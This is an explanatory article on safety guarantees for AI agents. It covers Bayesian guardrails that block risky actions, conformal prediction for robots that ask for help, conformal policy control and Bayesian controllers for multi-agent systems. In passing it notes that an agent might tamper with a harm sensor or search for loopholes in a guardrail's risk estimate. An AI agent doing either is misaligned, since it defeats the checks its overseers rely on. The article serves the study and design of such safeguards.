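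## Safety bounds with and without a posterior

A sublinear regret bound still allows disastrous mistakes, as long as they become rare. When an action could do irreversible harm, an agent needs a limit on the risk of that particular action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives such a limit from a posterior. Other researchers use records of past cases instead, which gives a weaker guarantee but requires no posterior.

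### The most cautious plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail, a program that checks each action before the agent takes it. The guardrail keeps a posterior over theories of the world. Each theory assigns probabilities to the agent's observations and to the harm an action might cause.

The average of these harm probabilities can be misleading. Suppose one theory has a posterior probability of 5% and implies a 90% risk, while all the others imply no risk. The average risk is 4.5%, but if the first theory is true, the action will probably do harm. The guardrail therefore uses the highest risk implied by any still-plausible theory, and blocks the action if that risk exceeds a threshold. Posterior alignment alone would not be enough to build this guardrail, because an aligned language model forecasts only the average risk.

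The first theorem covers observations that are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If the list of theories is countable, no two theories are the same, and the true theory i* has a nonzero prior, the posterior probability of i* approaches 1. Write D for the data and h_i for the risk under theory i, and let m be the theory with the largest product of posterior and risk. Once i* is the most probable theory,

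P(i* | D) × h_m ≥ P(m | D) × h_m ≥ P(i* | D) × h_i*

so h_m is at least the true risk. This happens after some finite number of observations, but the theorem doesn't give the number, so an operator can't tell when the guardrail has become reliable.

Because an agent's observations also depend on its earlier actions, the posterior may never settle on the true theory. The second theorem assumes only that the posterior keeps some weight on that theory.

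### Why the true theory keeps some weight

After an observation z, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a rival theory j against the true theory by P_j(z)/P_i*(z). Since z comes from the true theory, the expected multiplier is

Σ_z P_i*(z) × P_j(z)/P_i*(z) = Σ_z P_j(z) ≤ 1

where the sum covers the outcomes that the true theory allows. Take the coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and suppose it really favours heads. A head, with probability 0.8, divides the odds against the truth by four, and a tail, with probability 0.2, multiplies them by four. The expected multiplier is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.

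The same is true of the combined odds of all rivals. The quantity 1/P(i* | D) is one plus those odds, so it never rises in expectation. Ville's inequality states that a nonnegative quantity of this kind has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(i* | D) ≥ δ × P(i*) at every step

If two theories have equal prior probability and δ = 0.1, the posterior probability of the true theory has at most a 10% chance of ever falling below 0.05. This limit covers the whole run, so an agent can't get around it by choosing when to act.

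The guardrail ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is below δ × P(i*), the true theory i* stays in this candidate set throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the highest risk under any theory in the set is at least the true risk.

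The guarantee has demanding requirements:

- The true theory must be in the set. If a coin is fair but the set contains only the 80% and 20% theories, the posterior keeps swinging between near certainty in one and near certainty in the other.
- Its prior must be above zero, and the designer needs a lower limit on that prior to choose α.
- The posterior must be exact, or its error must have a known limit.

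Keeping several theories helps when more data wouldn't distinguish them. Suppose one theory tracks actual harm and another tracks harm as recorded by a sensor. While the sensor works, both predict the same observations. With a small enough α, both stay in the candidate set, and the guardrail can block tampering with the sensor if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

### Exploding slot machines

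Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on a bandit with ten arms, each with ten yes/no features that the agent can see. Each feature on a hidden list raises an arm's average reward by one. An episode lasts up to 25 rounds, but if a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The agent seeks high rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety. The exact posterior is easy to compute because there are only 1,024 possible lists.

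Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail given the true list almost eliminated explosions when it blocked all but very low-risk actions. When it allowed risks of up to 10% per action, explosions were common, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of an explosion. A guardrail based on the average risk also prevented explosions at strict settings, but allowed many at looser ones and generally earned less than the one given the list.

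The second theorem's guardrail rarely blocked anything when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it blocked almost every action, so the agent was safe but earned little. Intermediate values worked about as well as using the average risk.

The theorem doesn't cover those intermediate values. Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee when α is above about 0.001, and a guarantee with δ = 0.1 requires α below 0.0001. With α that small, all 1,024 lists are in the candidate set before the first action. An arm is then allowed only if it would be safe even if all its features raised the reward. If no arm passes, the episode ends, and the agent never collects the evidence that would rule out the lists under which the arms are unsafe.

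### When an approximation drops the true theory

Suppose an agent wants to delete some old files. Under the theory "unused", no program ever reads them, and deleting them causes damage with probability 0.01. Under the theory "in use", some program reads them on half of all days, chosen at random, and deleting them causes damage with probability 0.9. The prior gives each theory probability 0.5, and "in use" is true. The guardrail uses δ = 0.1 and α = 0.04 and blocks actions with a risk above 5%.

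By chance, nobody reads the files for three days. A day with no reads has probability 1 under "unused" and 0.5 under "in use", so the correct posterior for "in use" is 0.125/1.125, or 0.111. The table compares this with three approximations. The last column gives the probability that the guardrail ever drops the true theory, if the agent keeps watching.

| Updating method | Posterior for "in use" | Highest plausible risk | Decision | Ever drops the truth |
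|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.111 | 0.9 | Block | 3.1% |
| Counts each day twice | 0.015 | 0.01 | Allow | 12.5% |
| Keeps only the likeliest theory | 0 | 0.01 | Allow | 50% |
| Gives each day half weight | 0.261 | 0.9 | Block | 0.1% |

The second and third methods allow an action with a 90% risk, and both exceed the 10% failure rate that the theorem permits. Keeping only the most likely theory is the simplest approximation that Bengio and colleagues mention.

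Underweighting evidence is safe here and, as the proof shows, in general. If a reasoner raises every likelihood to the same power below 1, the expected multiplier for a rival's odds is still at most 1, so the true theory keeps its guaranteed weight. However, false alarms take longer to rule out. Counting evidence twice squares the multiplier. In this example, a quiet day then multiplies the odds against the true theory by four instead of two, and the expected multiplier rises from 1 to 2.

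Other errors need explicit limits. If an approximation always gives the true theory at least half its correct weight, halving α restores the guarantee. A limit on total variation distance helps only if it is smaller than δ × P(i*) − α. In the bandit experiment with δ = 0.1, the limit would have to be below 0.0001.

Bengio and colleagues list approximation error among their open problems. They suggest training a neural network in advance to estimate the posterior quickly. But they note that such networks can fail on unusual or adversarial inputs, and that an agent might learn to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate. A small average error would give little protection against an agent that searches for the cases where the estimate is wrong.

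*Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Pituk and colleagues in which Bayesian neural networks using common approximate inference methods sometimes forgot earlier data.

### A guarantee that uses only ranks

Conformal prediction does not use a posterior. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls, the robot should ask which one. In the paper's system, KnowNo, a language model proposes four next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. The program keeps the options whose probability is above a threshold. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out; otherwise it asks a person.

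The threshold comes from N past cases whose correct option is known. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. For a permitted failure rate ε, let k be (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and let q be the k-th smallest score. In a new case, the program keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q, so it keeps the correct option exactly when that option's score is at most q. If the old and new cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to N + 1, and ties can only help. Therefore

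P(the program keeps the correct option) ≥ k/(N + 1) ≥ 1 − ε

With 99 past cases and ε = 0.15, k is 85 and the guarantee is 85%.

This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A useless model that gave all five options a probability of 0.2 in every case would have a threshold of 0.2, so the program would keep all five options and the robot would always ask for help. Accurate probabilities still matter for efficiency, because they make the sets of options as small as possible on average.

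Ren and colleagues' results show this trade-off. In kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time with both PaLM-2L and GPT-3.5. It asked for help 67% of the time with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options. Without help, PaLM-2L chose correctly only 62% of the time.

If people answer its questions correctly, the robot's choice of plan is covered by the guarantee, but the physical execution of that plan is not. The robot completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks with PaLM-2L.

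For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences and score each by its worst step. A guarantee for each step doesn't provide the same level of guarantee for the whole task. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, the whole task may succeed anywhere from 50% to 95% of the time, depending on how often the errors coincide. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make the same point about calibration in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, and found that errors at different steps of real agent runs are related. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) also treats an agent's whole run, from the prompt and tool calls to the final answer, as one case.

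Sequence-level calibration met its 75% success target in a food-sorting task. The robot's plans were right in 76% of trials, but it needed help at least once in 92% of trials.

The guarantee is also only an average over cases. A robot could be right 94% of the time on nine tenths of its tasks and 4% of the time on the rest, and still reach 85% overall. This is dangerous if the rare cases are the harmful ones. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) point out that harmless details in an agent's email can hide errors in a critical field such as the recipient. They set a separate threshold and risk limit for each kind of field, but have to pool the rarest kinds because they lack data.

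### When the agent changes its own behaviour

Past cases stop being representative when an agent adopts a new policy. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, address this by using the one part of the change that the agent knows exactly, which is how its own action probabilities differ. Their method starts with a safe policy π₀, whose risk is acceptable, and a new policy π₁ that may perform better but has not been tested. It blends them by limiting how much more often the agent may take an action than the safe policy would:

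π_β(action) ∝ min( π₁(action), β × π₀(action) )

Suppose the safe policy takes a bold action 10% of the time and a cautious one 90%, while the new policy takes them 80% and 20% of the time. With β = 2, both terms equal 0.2, so the blended policy takes each action half the time. If the bold action causes harm 20% of the time and the cautious one never does, the risk is 2% under the safe policy, 16% under the new one and 10% under the blend.

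The agent doesn't know these risks, so it estimates them from the safe policy's record. Past bold actions count five times, because the blend takes them five times as often, and cautious ones count 0.56 times. The estimate also includes the worst possible outcome for the next action. The method raises β from its safest value and stops before the estimated risk exceeds the chosen limit r. For losses between 0 and 1, Prinster and colleagues prove that

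expected loss ≤ r + max(r, 1 − r) × s

where s is the expected relative change in β when one past case is replaced by another. With r = 0.1 and s = 0.05, the bound is 0.145.

In one test, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences in a simulated biomolecular design task. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. The method kept the infeasible share near the chosen limit. Limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Limits that loose are acceptable when the only consequence is a failed design, but not when failures could cause serious harm.

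The theorem also assumes exact weights for the past cases, which the researchers could only approximate. It requires the situations the agent faces to stay similar, so it covers changes in the agent's behaviour but not in its environment.

### Bayes' rule in the controller

In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Papamarkou and colleagues propose keeping the posterior outside the language model. They argue that language models need not be Bayesian, but that the program coordinating them should make decisions consistent with Bayes' rule. Some question-asking agents already update beliefs outside the model, and the proposal extends this approach to choices such as which tool to call, when to stop and when to ask a person.

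In their main example, several agents write and check a program, and the controller tracks the probability that the program will pass its tests. When agent i sends a message z, the controller updates its belief about the outcome y:

new belief(y) ∝ old belief(y) × P_i(z | y)^(w_i)

The weight w_i reflects how reliable the agent has been. The controller runs another check only if the information is worth more than the resources the check uses.

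Suppose the program has a 60% chance of working, and a reviewing agent approves 90% of working programs and 45% of faulty ones. One approval doubles the odds that the program works, raising the probability to 75%. If releasing a faulty program incurs a loss of 10 and running the full tests incurs a loss of 1, the expected loss from releasing the program untested is 2.5, so the controller should run the tests. Three independent approvals would raise the probability to 92% and reduce the expected loss to 0.77, so the controller should skip the tests.

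But if the three reviews come from the same model and always agree, they should count as one, and skipping the tests is a mistake. Giving each review a weight of 1/3 produces the correct 75%. If the reviews were independent, the same weights would discard real evidence, so the controller has to know how correlated the agents' errors are.

The strongest objection, which Papamarkou and colleagues discuss, is that this replaces one difficult requirement with another. The designer has to specify how probable each possible message is under each outcome instead of assuming that a language model has the right posterior. This is hard because messages are long, depend on context and may be written to persuade. The researchers answer that the controller can learn these probabilities from past messages and their outcomes, recalibrate them as new data arrive, and use low weights when in doubt.

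That answer is convincing for software tests, where outcomes are plentiful and easy to check. It is much weaker for rare disasters, which leave few outcomes to learn from, and giving evidence a low weight can't correct it when it supports the wrong conclusion. Papamarkou and colleagues offer their examples as design patterns, without experiments or a new guarantee. They also acknowledge that there is little evidence so far that ordinary prompting performs worse because it lacks an explicit Bayesian controller.
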